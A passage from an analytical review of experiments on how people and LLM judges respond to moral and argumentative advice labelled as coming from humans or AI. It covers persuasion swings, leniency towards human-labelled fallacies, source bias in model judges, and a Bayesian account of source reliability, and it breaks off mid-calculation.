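People may trust an AI adviser less because they judge its reasoning more harshly or because they expect its future advice to be worse. The British studies support the second explanation more, mostly because of the questions participants were asked. Participants never rated the justification. The largest gap was on the question about trusting the adviser with other issues, and the fluke result is explicitly about future advice. In the laptop experiment, Landes and colleagues asked about both the justification and the adviser, and only the ratings of the adviser clearly differed.

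Whether people expect to agree with an adviser in future does not fully explain their greater trust in humans. Participants who did not expect to agree consistently with either kind of adviser still trusted the human more, and the military participants objected in principle to a computer's morals. They also said they distrusted the AI's moral reasoning as well as its reliability, so some people may not judge the two separately.

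The short justifications may have made the type of adviser matter more than it would in ordinary use. A sentence saying that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences states a familiar principle and gives participants almost no reasoning to check, so they must judge its author's trustworthiness by what they already think of experts and machines. Chatbot users can usually read several paragraphs and ask questions.

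Showing participants each adviser's track record would help separate the explanations. The human and the AI could come with the same ten earlier answers to problems about family, money, work and medical care, and participants could rate the new argument before they rated the adviser. If the gap in trust disappeared, it would have come from predictions people make when they know little about an adviser. If the gap remained even though participants rated the argument equally for both advisers, they would be objecting to an AI in the role of moral adviser.

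## How far moral advice changes minds under each label

People say they trust a human's moral advice more than an AI's, but they may follow the AI's advice anyway. To measure influence, experimenters advise some people to choose one option in a dilemma and others to choose the other. The difference between the two groups' answers, or the swing, would be about zero if everyone ignored the advice. If people discount advice from an AI, the swing should be smaller when the advice is labeled as coming from an AI than when it is labeled as coming from a human.

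### A chatbot that argued both sides

For *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its advice switched unpredictably between yes and no as they rephrased the question.

They then showed US residents one of these answers before asking for their own judgment of the trolley problem or its footbridge version. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same answer attributed to a moral adviser. Under both labels, most people in the footbridge dilemma said that pushing the man was right if the answer favoured the sacrifice and wrong if the answer opposed it. The advice also shifted judgments in the ordinary trolley problem, though by less.

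Most participants didn't notice this influence. While 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, only 67% thought the other participants would have. Participants were assigned their advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views without it. But the judgments participants said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they had read.

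The size of the influence is less certain, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants. They excluded the rest, who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards. People who thought pushing was wrong may have been more likely to misremember advice to push, and excluding them would make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

### Taking the argument away

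ChatGPT's advice might have had this influence because of its arguments. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with a second footbridge experiment, in which half the participants saw only the recommendation, without the arguments. They ran it in May 2023, with 1,269 participants after exclusions, and published the final version of the paper in 2026 as *Justification optional*. By then ChatGPT had begun to recognize the trolley problem and no longer took a side, so its December 2022 answers were out of date.

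The table gives the percentage of participants in each experiment who said it was right to push.

| Experiment and advice | Source named | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with argument | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2022, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023, with argument | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
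| 2023, without argument | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2023, without argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The arguments made no detectable difference under either label. The average swing was 50 points with an argument and about 57 without one. Allowing for chance, an argument could have added at most three points to the swing.

Krügel and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT's influence was about the same as the moral adviser's, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested whether the percentages differed among the groups advised to push, and separately among the groups advised not to. A label that weakens advice would slightly lower the first set of percentages and raise the second, so each test could miss the effect. The difference between the two sets was smaller under the ChatGPT label in all three comparisons. In the 2023 experiment, the average gap between the labels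 is about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way (calculated from the published percentages and group sizes). In the 2022 experiment, the gap was 17 points and not quite statistically significant. These results suggest that the ChatGPT label made the advice somewhat less influential, though most of the influence remained. The title "moral adviser" implies some authority, which may account for part of the gap.

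Participants in the second experiment also rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of its source, from 0 to 6. The advice was worded identically under both labels. Among those who had followed advice with an argument, ChatGPT scored lower than the moral adviser on authority (2.79 against 3.19), but its advice scored higher on plausibility (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues think people followed the advice first and justified it afterwards, and that those advised by ChatGPT told themselves the advice was plausible because they couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority.

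A simpler explanation is that different people followed each source. A reader may follow a moral adviser out of respect for the title, but someone who sees no authority in a chatbot will follow it mainly if the advice seems convincing. ChatGPT's followers would then include fewer people who found the advice weak. The ratings fit this explanation. When the advice came with an argument, ChatGPT's followers rated it 0.52 points more plausible than the moral adviser's followers did, but the difference across all participants was only 0.19 points.

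### The uncle's laptop

The laptop experiment was the first of three studies by Landes and colleagues. Each of the 189 participants considered six everyday dilemmas and read either altruistic advice on all of them (such as keeping the promise) or egoistic advice on all of them (such as selling for $300). Some participants believed all the advice came from ChatGPT, and the rest believed it all came from the philosopher. They then said what should be done on a slider from −50 for the egoistic option to 50 for the altruistic one.

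People who read egoistic advice gave more egoistic answers than people who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and about 15 under the other. The 2.1-point difference between those gaps is far from statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants found the advice equally persuasive whoever they thought had written it.

But an experiment this small can miss a real difference. The standard error, which is the typical amount the estimate would vary if the experimenters repeated the study with new people, is about 5.5 points. The true difference could plausibly lie up to two standard errors from the estimate, anywhere from about 9 points in favour of one label to 13 in favour of the other. The data are consistent with no difference at all, but also with a label that halves the influence of the advice. The study would have needed about 1,000 participants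 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large.

The study also can't show that the advisers' influence is out of line with their reliability ratings. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the reliability of the philosopher's moral advice at 57.6 and ChatGPT's at 51.1, about 11% lower. If influence were exactly proportional to these ratings, the swing would be only about a point and a half smaller under the ChatGPT label, a difference too small for this study to detect.

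### An AI with a record of nonsense

The second study is a much better test of that, because the gap in ratings was large. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half the participants useful advice on problems they typed in, and gave the rest advice that only looked useful. When someone in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants.

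AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice on the original dilemma, in the wording from the first study, and participants answered again. Those who had seen useful advice earlier rated its quality at about 80 out of 100 by the end, while those who had seen nonsense rated it at about 51. The second group also trusted it less and said they would be less willing to follow it.

Yet seeing nonsense advice did not detectably weaken the adviser's influence. The swing was about 24 points among people who had seen useful advice and 29 points among those who had seen nonsense. Given the margin of error, the nonsense could have reduced the swing by at most about 5 points. The reduction would have been about 9 points if influence had been proportional to the final quality ratings. In this study, then, people followed the adviser more closely than their opinion of it would suggest.

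Participants may not have ignored the system's record altogether. Before the final advice, people who had seen nonsense rated the system's quality at only about 17 out of 100, so the sensible advice repaired much of its reputation. A bad reputation might matter more if the final advice were mediocre or hard to judge. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas because advice labeled as ChatGPT's had clearly swayed people in them. That advice had a significant effect in only three of the six dilemmas in the first study, so effects this large may not be typical.

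Egoistic advice from AdviceAI moved people by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for altruistic advice, even though people trusted AdviceAI less when it gave egoistic advice. But most participants had started on the altruistic side of the scale, so they had more room to move in the egoistic direction.

### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

The third study tested whether people were weighing the reasons or deferring to the advice. Its 663 participants tried out the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the egoistic option to all of them. One group read the advice from the earlier studies, which mentioned extra income and future tech upgrades. Another read a recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral description of the dilemma to match the length of the original advice. The last group read that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for $200,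 and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" favoured the sale.

The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the egoistic option. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it, an effect Landes and colleagues had not predicted. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the bare recommendation.

Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to an AI case by case. People seem to check each piece of advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, adopt its conclusion. Landes and colleagues compare this to running code after checking only that it seems good enough to try. Participants did not seem to be weighing the reasons, since good reasons persuaded them no more than none did. They also did not seem to be deferring to the AI because of its reputation, since its record did not matter in the second study.

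The comparison between advice with good reasons and advice with none is too imprecise to support this inference. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. That difference could easily be chance, but a difference of 7 points is also within the margin of error, and it would mean that good reasons doubled the effect.

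People who received the bare recommendation also had a reason to follow it, because the neutral description that came next mentioned both prices and the online price was higher. The recommendation may have made them reconsider the extra $100 and decide that it mattered more than they had thought. The footbridge experiment has the same weakness, since people already know from the dilemma that five lives are at stake. A better test would use a reason that readers couldn't supply themselves, such as the uncle's plan to resell the laptop at a profit. If that moved people more than a bare recommendation did, they would be weighing reasons after all.

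The third study also had no participants who answered twice without receiving advice in between. Some people may become more willing to choose the egoistic option when they consider the question a second time. In the second study, people whose AdviceAI had been useful moved about 18 points towards the egoistic option when it recommended that option, but only 6 points towards the altruistic option when it recommended that one. A general drift of about 6 points towards egoism would explain the imbalance, but so would the lack of room at the altruistic end of the scale. Such a drift could account for most of the bare recommendation's effect.

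The participants' own accounts are also evidence against deference. They said that the good reasons made them rethink their answers more than the bare recommendation did, and they mostly denied that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their minds. These reports may be unreliable, though, because people in the 2022 footbridge experiment didn't notice how much the advice had influenced them.

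Case-by-case deference is therefore a reasonable explanation, but it hasn't been established. The experiments more firmly support the narrower claim that spelling out the reasons adds little to a recommendation when readers already know the main considerations, and that obvious nonsense can make the recommendation backfire. Neither this study nor the one before it had a human adviser, so they can't show whether people would treat a person's advice the same way. In the 2023 footbridge experiment, some people did have a human adviser, and the argument made no more difference when it came from the human than when it came from ChatGPT.

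### Other dilemmas and other human advisers

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four experiments in German with a wider range of dilemmas and several kinds of human adviser. ChatGPT wrote the advice, and each piece came with a short justification.

The first experiment had 1,168 participants, most of them students, and compared advice labeled as ChatGPT's with advice labeled as a moral expert's. Compared with no advice, deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% under the AI label and 78% under the human label. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label. People's choices matched the advice 54.8% of the time under the AI label and 54.1% under the human label. The experimenters chose the direction of the advice at random, so people who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. The advice therefore had little influence under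 either label, and reversing its direction shifted choices by 8 to 10 percentage points.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow moral advice because dilemmas are a burden and any recommendation offers an easy way out. If so, people should follow advice more often when the choice is more painful. The dilemmas in Wolff's experiment ranged from choosing between a train and a bus to sacrificing someone's life, but people followed the advice about equally often in the easy and the hard ones.

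The second experiment tested 754 participants on 20 everyday dilemmas and presented the human advice as the majority view in a survey. Both altruistic and egoistic advice changed people's choices, whether it was attributed to the AI or the survey. But when a dilemma concerned a stranger, people followed altruistic advice more often if it was attributed to humans. Wolff had instead expected human advice to have more influence in dilemmas about friends and family, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

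In the third experiment, 361 people saw advice from an AI and a human side by side, with a photograph of the supposed human. This should make a preference easier to detect, because when the advisers disagree, following one means rejecting the other. Across the four dilemmas, participants sided with the AI in 361 of the decisions where the advisers disagreed and with the human in 352. They tended to follow whichever adviser they rated as more helpful, but they gave those ratings after deciding, so they may have called an adviser helpful because they had agreed with it.

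In the fourth experiment, 358 people made a decision before they saw any advice. When the advice opposed their decision, 16.7% changed their minds if it came from a previous participant and 13.1% if it came from ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. People gave up an egoistic or utilitarian choice more readily than an altruistic or deontological one. Of the 103 who had refused to push the man off the footbridge, five changed their minds after advice to push.

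This result contrasts sharply with the American footbridge experiments, in which most people who read advice to push said that pushing was right. The samples differed, and the American experiments counted only people who remembered the advice correctly. Timing probably matters too, because the Americans read the advice before answering. Someone who has already said that pushing is wrong would have to contradict themselves to follow advice to push. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel in which they have already taken sides may be closer to Wolff's participants.

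Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four public policy proposals, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference. The messages increased support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about one point smaller under the AI label than under the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The increases under the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.1 points.

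### How large a label effect could be

None of these experiments reports a statistically significant overall difference in influence between human and AI advisers, but some could have missed larger differences than others. The table compares those that used separate groups of readers for each label and gives enough information to calculate a margin of error for each. Influence is the average swing, except in the policy experiment, where it is the average change in support. Some figures are approximate because they come from published percentages or test statistics.

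| Experiment | Influence, in points | Difference between labels | Margin of error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, first study | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2022 | 46 | 17, human ahead | 17 |
| Krügel and colleagues, 2023 | 53 | 9, human ahead | 9 |
| Wolff, first experiment | 9 | 1, AI ahead | 5 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 10 | 1, human ahead | 2 |

The tightest limit comes from the policy experiment, where the AI label reduced the messages' influence by at most about 3 of the 10 points, if at all. Wolff's first experiment limits the human advantage to about 4 points out of 9. The 2023 footbridge experiment limits it to about a third of the moral adviser's influence, but also suggests that the true advantage is above zero. The laptop study and the 2022 footbridge experiment are too small to rule out a large advantage.

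An AI label therefore doesn't remove most of the influence of advice, though it may remove some. All five rows of the table are consistent with a loss of a tenth to a fifth, and no loss at all fits nearly as well. Either way, someone who says they distrust AI advice on moral questions is unlikely to be well protected from its influence.

Two further results from the policy experiment suggest that the AI label makes messages less persuasive to some people. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the messages were 1.8 points less persuasive under the AI label, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This comparison is not fully randomized, because the researchers excluded readers who doubted their label, and more people doubted the human label than the AI one. Among older readers, the gap was 3.1 points and remained statistically significant after a correction for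 testing several groups.

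## Whether readers catch bad arguments under a human or an AI label

Most of the advice in the persuasion experiments was reasonable, so readers who followed it without checking did themselves little harm. The nonsense about sentient laptops backfired, but most bad arguments are harder to spot. Human review depends on people noticing subtler mistakes, and Nahar and colleagues tested whether an authorship label affects how well people catch them.

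### Thirty-two comments under five labels

In January 2026, Nahar and colleagues showed 32 news headlines to each of 505 people in the US, with a reader's comment under every headline. Half of the comments contained one of eight fallacies, which are errors of reasoning that can make a weak argument look convincing. In an appeal to tradition, someone argues that people should keep doing something because they have long done it. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years, so people should stick with the tradition. A hasty generalization is a conclusion drawn from too few cases, for example that a toothpaste must be great because four out of five dentists recommend it, when the company asked only five.

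The study randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 100 people each. All participants first read a short introduction to fallacies, so they knew to look for faulty reasoning. One group was then told that a human wrote all the comments, another that an AI did, a third that a human did with AI assistance, and a fourth that an AI did with human assistance. The fifth was told nothing about who wrote them. All the groups read the same comments, which people had in fact written with AI assistance. Each headline came with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others, so differences between topics can't explain the results.

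Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The last column of the table shows their sensitivity to reasoning quality, which is the average rating for sound comments minus the average for fallacious ones.

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
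| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |

Readers who saw the human label were 71% less sensitive to fallacies than those who saw no label. They rated the fallacious comments above 3 ("somewhat logically accurate") and not far below the sound ones. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

The label effect, and its division into human premium and AI penalty, therefore depends on which comments one looks at:

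| | Sound comments | Fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Human premium | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| AI penalty | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Only the label effect and the human premium for fallacious comments are statistically significant. The AI penalty is negative because the AI label raised the rating slightly, though this could be due to chance. The results were nearly identical among the 415 people who remembered which label they had seen.

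Readers gave the 32 comments an average rating of 3.56 under the human label and 3.17 under the AI label. Those who saw the human label were also much worse at telling good comments from bad ones. Without that second result, the gap in ratings would have looked like ordinary prejudice against AI.

### Leniency towards human authors

People who believed an AI wrote the comments rated them about the same as people who knew nothing about the author. Those who believed a human wrote them rated them differently, which suggests leniency towards humans more than harshness towards AI.

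The gap between sound and fallacious comments was slightly narrower under the AI label than under no label, although the forecasting research suggested that an AI label would widen it. The label therefore doesn't seem to have made readers more careful.

If readers without a label assumed an AI had written the comments, their low ratings would already include any AI penalty, but it seems unlikely that enough of them assumed this to explain the ratings. On Zhu and Molnar's model of a reader in doubt, someone who thought human and AI authors equally likely would rate the fallacious comments about 2.94, halfway between 3.35 and 2.53. The actual average was 2.40, so the model fits only if nearly all these readers thought an AI wrote the comments. Most of the unlabelled readers in the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues made no such assumption. The case for leniency also doesn't rest entirely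 on the unlabelled group, since a reader who scores fallacious comments almost as high as sound ones is judging them badly whatever anyone else assumed.

Zhang and Gosline proposed something similar in 2023. They used the term "human favoritism" for their finding that people valued advertisements and campaign messages more when they knew a human had written them, but not less when they knew an AI had. People who knew that a human professional had written a text were willing to pay about 20% more for it. Zhang and Gosline told another group that the texts came from leading professionals, ChatGPT-4 or the two working together, but not who had written which. That group didn't value the professionals' texts more, so hearing that talented people were involved wasn't enough to produce the effect.

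Zhang and Gosline found that a human label slightly raised ratings of competent professional writing. Nahar and colleagues found no such increase for sound comments, even though an average of 3.77 out of 5 left plenty of room for one. A general fondness for human work should have raised the scores of both sound and fallacious comments, but the human label helped only the fallacious ones, so "favouritism" is a slightly misleading word for the 2026 result.

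They also seem to disagree about mixed authorship. Zhang and Gosline found no premium for advertisements that ChatGPT-4 had drafted and a human expert had finished, whereas readers in the fallacy experiment were as lenient when the label was "human with AI assistance" as when it was "human". But readers in the fallacy experiment mostly took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's opinions that an AI had tidied up, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had checked. Leniency may therefore depend on whose ideas readers think they are reading. If so, honest labelling won't prevent it. "Human with AI assistance" was the only true label in the experiment, and readers who saw it were among the worst at catching fallacies.

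*Human Bias in the Face of AI* found that raters preferred texts labelled as human. It interprets this as a bias against AI, but favouritism towards humans would produce the same result.

### Missing a flaw or forgiving it

Readers who saw the human label may not have noticed the fallacies, or they may have noticed but not minded much, since people write loosely in comment sections and a generous reader can work out what they meant. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the comments but not to identify their flaws, so the ratings fit either explanation.

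Participants under the two labels that put a human first took 25 minutes and 5 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes and 17 seconds for everyone else, a difference of about six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues infer that these readers relied on the label as a shortcut instead of working through the reasoning. The reading times offer some support for this, but the extra time could also be a result of finding fallacies, because someone who spots a problem may stop to reread the comment or think about how low to score it.

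Readers who saw the human label were just as confident about fallacious comments as about sound ones (averaging 3.79 and 3.78 on a five-point scale). Only readers who saw no label were significantly less confident about the fallacious comments, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93). So readers had little sense of when they were misjudging a comment, although someone who noticed a fallacy and chose to overlook it could also be confident.

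Trust followed the same pattern as the ratings of fallacious comments. Participants' average trust in the commenter was 3.69 out of 5 under the human label, 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 without a label. They rated their trust after reading all 32 comments, so those who had found the comments logical may have trusted the commenter for that reason. We therefore can't tell from these ratings whether people checked less because they trusted more.

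*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on attention. The study tracked the eyes of 40 people as they each read 12 answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and the labels were sometimes false. People looked at the label more often when it said a human had written the answer, and at the answer more often when the label said an AI had. They also trusted the same answers slightly more under the human label (3.80 against 3.67 out of 5).

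This supports the idea that people feel less need to examine a text they think a human wrote. Sun and colleagues didn't plant mistakes in the texts, so the result doesn't show that the extra reading under an AI label helps people catch them. An experimenter could learn whether people miss flaws or forgive them by having readers mark the sentence where an argument goes wrong before they rate the argument.

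### The same financial advice in three styles

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) also found that a human label can help more than an AI label hurts, but it offers little evidence that people scrutinize AI advice more closely. In the experiment, 285 US adults read advice on decisions such as paying off a credit card or building up emergency savings. Each piece of advice came in three versions with the same facts, recommendation and main reasons, written to sound like a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner or somebody on an online forum. Some participants saw the matching label, some a wrong one and some none.

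Without any label, participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten questions. The largest gap, 0.60 standard deviations, was for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Part of what looks like a bias against AI advisers can therefore be a response to how they write. In the blind comparisons of moral advice, by contrast, readers liked GPT-4's texts at least as much as the human ones.

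*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a fuller report on the same experiment, separates the effects of the labels from those of the styles. Compared with no label, the AI label made no significant difference to how people rated the message, its safety, its attention to risk or its author's knowledge. An expert label raised ratings of the author's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations and of the message by 0.19. As with the advertisements, the AI label did not detectably lower ratings, although the other label raised them.

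But the higher ratings seem to be a response to expertise, since the forum label also implied human authors and had no significant effect on any of the same ratings. In the fallacy experiment, by contrast, the word "human" alone made readers lenient towards anonymous commenters. The financial experiment may have been too small to detect a modest increase in ratings for ordinary people, but it would probably have detected a very large one.

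Kapadia and colleagues suggest that the AI label may have made people read more critically, because differences between the styles were most visible under it. People who saw the AI label rated the planner's style 0.49 standard deviations more readable than the AI's and 0.47 less likely to mislead. There are several reasons to doubt that the label had this effect. These comparisons were exploratory, and the gap in readability was slightly larger under the expert label, at 0.57. In the fuller report, the effects of style and label mostly added together, whereas more critical reading would have made the effect of style depend on the label. All three versions also gave essentially the same reasons, so anyone who rated them differently was responding to style, not to the quality of the reasoning. Responding to style could even make it harder to judge the reasoning.

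### AI judges and the same labels

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments, labels and rating scales to three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which newer models have since replaced. For each LLM, ratings of logical accuracy did not differ significantly between any two labels. The table compares the LLMs' average ratings with those of the human readers.

| Judge | Sound, human label | Sound, AI label | Fallacious, human label | Fallacious, AI label |
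|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.35 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.67 | 3.46 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 2.18 |

None of the models showed anything like the human readers' leniency towards fallacious comments labelled as human-written, but the labels may still have affected their scores. All three models scored both sound and fallacious comments lower under the AI label, and the five labels together had a small but statistically significant effect. On sound comments, the AI label lowered scores by 0.21 to 0.29 points compared with no label, while the human label changed them by at most 0.06. The models therefore leaned towards marking down AI-labelled comments without marking up human-labelled ones, the opposite of what people did. Sound comments also scored lower under the AI label when Nahar and colleagues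 told the models to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic, but these tests reused the same comments, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Experiments on other tasks have found much clearer source bias in LLMs. Sun and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how much they trusted health answers labelled as written by a human or an AI. Every model trusted the same answers more when they were labelled as human, and most of the differences were statistically significant. However, the models also preferred the answers that GPT-4o had actually written.

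The bias was even larger in judgments of literary style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus ride in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 LLMs which version better matched the intended style. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

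| Labels shown | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed the LLMs' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The original labels named Queneau, whose reputation might have explained the difference, but the LLMs showed a similar bias when choosing between "a human" and "an award-winning AI". In the fallacy experiment, by contrast, labels affected people far more than models.

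Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The models could tell from a comment's text whether it generalizes from five dentists, without using the label. Judgments of style have no comparable standard. Who wrote a health answer is relevant to whether one should trust it, so a model that considers the source may be answering the question it was asked. The label alone, however, is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is accurate.

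Some source biases depend on the author's nationality or on whether a model is told the work is its own, rather than on whether the author is human. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to zero when the author was "a person from China". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models scored identical work about 4.9 on average when the label named them as its source and about 4.5 when it named another.

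These biases vary from text to text, so averages can hide them. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored a text on another subject 0.28 points lower under a rival's label. So even though the averages in the fallacy experiment were stable, a label may still affect how a model judges a particular comment.

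### Neutral comments and moral arguments

Nahar and colleagues avoided subjects that people feel strongly about. Most of the headlines concerned digital rights, the environment or culture, and the researchers removed any that they or two LLMs considered politically biased or emotionally charged. That kept participants' opinions from interfering with their judgments of logic. But people usually have opinions on moral questions, and they may look hard for flaws in an argument they dislike whoever wrote it, which could make the human label matter less. The label could also matter more, if people assume that a human's bad moral argument still has a sound moral feeling behind it.

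The effect is unusually large for a change of label. Readers scored fallacious comments 0.82 points higher under the human label than under the AI label, while readers in the eye-tracking experiment scored health answers only 0.13 points higher under the human label, on a scale of the same length. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the health answers weren't selected for bad reasoning, and the label made almost no difference to sound comments in the fallacy experiment either. Still, such a large effect from a single experiment needs to be replicated with other people and other arguments. Half of the comments contained fallacies, probably a far higher share than most readers meet in ordinary life, and each participant saw the same label throughout. People who read a mix of human and AI arguments, most of them sound, might respond differently.

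Some of the comments may not have been fallacious either, and even experts often disagree about the fallacies in this collection. For example, if fear of snakes has saved lives in Nepal, that is a reason to keep the fear, so a reader who gives the comment a 4 may have understood it. Such cases can't explain why the labels mattered, since every group read the same comments, but they mean that some of the leniency towards human authors may have been fair.

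Disputes like this would be more common in ethics. Suppose someone argues for selling the laptop to the uncle because "our family has always looked after its own". One reader will see an appeal to tradition, and another will see a reminder of what relatives owe each other.

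## When the source is a good reason to judge an argument differently

People often have good reason to consider the source of an argument. As Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, an argument for a medical treatment should count for more from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. Readers in the fallacy experiment were more lenient towards the same bad comments when they thought a human had written them. Whether a label effect like this is a mistake depends on whether the label tells readers something they need to know and can't get from the text.

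### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Suppose people should keep their promises even when it costs them $100, and the seller promised the laptop to the uncle. It follows that the seller should let the uncle have it, whether a philosopher or ChatGPT makes the argument. A reader would be mistaken to accept both premises but reject the conclusion because ChatGPT wrote the argument, or to accept a bad inference because a philosopher made it.

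But an argument also needs true premises, and readers rarely check them all. An argument for a new way of allocating donated kidneys might claim that it would save 200 more patients a year. Anyone can see why that would count in its favour, but few readers would check the number. The rest rely on testimony, which means taking another person's word for it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, calls this empirical moral deference and finds little wrong with it. Someone deciding whether to eat meat can reasonably trust a scientist about which animals can suffer.

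If readers take a premise on trust, a reason to doubt the author is also a reason to doubt the premise. In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn similarly treat arguments that attack a person instead of the person's case as partly about how reliable a source is.

### How content and source combine

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and it shows how much difference a source should make. The reader starts with a prior, which is the probability they gave the conclusion before reading the argument. They then consider how likely they would be to meet this argument if the conclusion were right, and how likely if it were wrong:

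P(right | argument) = P(right) × P(argument | right) / [P(right) × P(argument | right) + P(wrong) × P(argument | wrong)]

If a source is equally likely to give an argument whether its conclusion is right or wrong, the argument should not change the reader's mind. The more likely the source is to give it when the conclusion is right than when it is wrong, the more it should persuade them. Applying this to ethics assumes that moral questions have right answers. Readers who doubt that can take "right" to mean the conclusion they would reach after thinking the question through with all the facts.

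Hahn and colleagues bring in the source by averaging over the chance that it is reliable and the chance that it isn't:

P(report | right) = P(report | right, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | right, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same equation with "wrong" in place of "right" gives the other probability. Doubt about a source therefore limits how much its report should change a reader's belief. Suppose that a source has a 60% chance of being reliable. If reliable, it reports conclusive evidence when the conclusion is right and never when it is wrong. If unreliable, it reports the evidence half the time either way. The chance of seeing the report is then 80% if the conclusion is right and 20% if it is wrong. A reader who began by giving the conclusion a 50% chance of being right should now give it 80%, even though the evidence would settle the question if it were certain to be true.

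People's judgments partly follow this pattern. In one of two experiments by Hahn and colleagues, 97 sixth-form students in Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, a man claims that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. He had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students thought both the number of experiments and the source should matter, and the number mattered more when the source was good.

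In the other experiment, 120 students in Cardiff said how strongly they believed an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a recommendation from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only when the recommendation relied on praise from athletes and a tester. It made no detectable difference when the recommendation cited laboratory tests, or when it contained only enthusiastic remarks about the bubbles. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

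Hahn and colleagues consider these results compatible with the theorem, since a better source can add less when an argument has already changed people's beliefs a lot. But the result for the laboratory tests is hard to defend as good reasoning, because a spammer can invent a test as easily as a quotation. The impressive figures may have distracted students from considering their source.

### A friend and a debater

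Suppose a reader gives a moral claim a 0.5 probability of being right, then reads a convincing argument for it. The argument could come from a careful friend or a skilled debater. As illustrative numbers, say the friend produces an argument this convincing with probability 0.8 when its conclusion is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The debater can make almost anything sound good, and produces one with probability 0.9 when the conclusion is right and 0.8 when it is wrong.

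After the friend's argument: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

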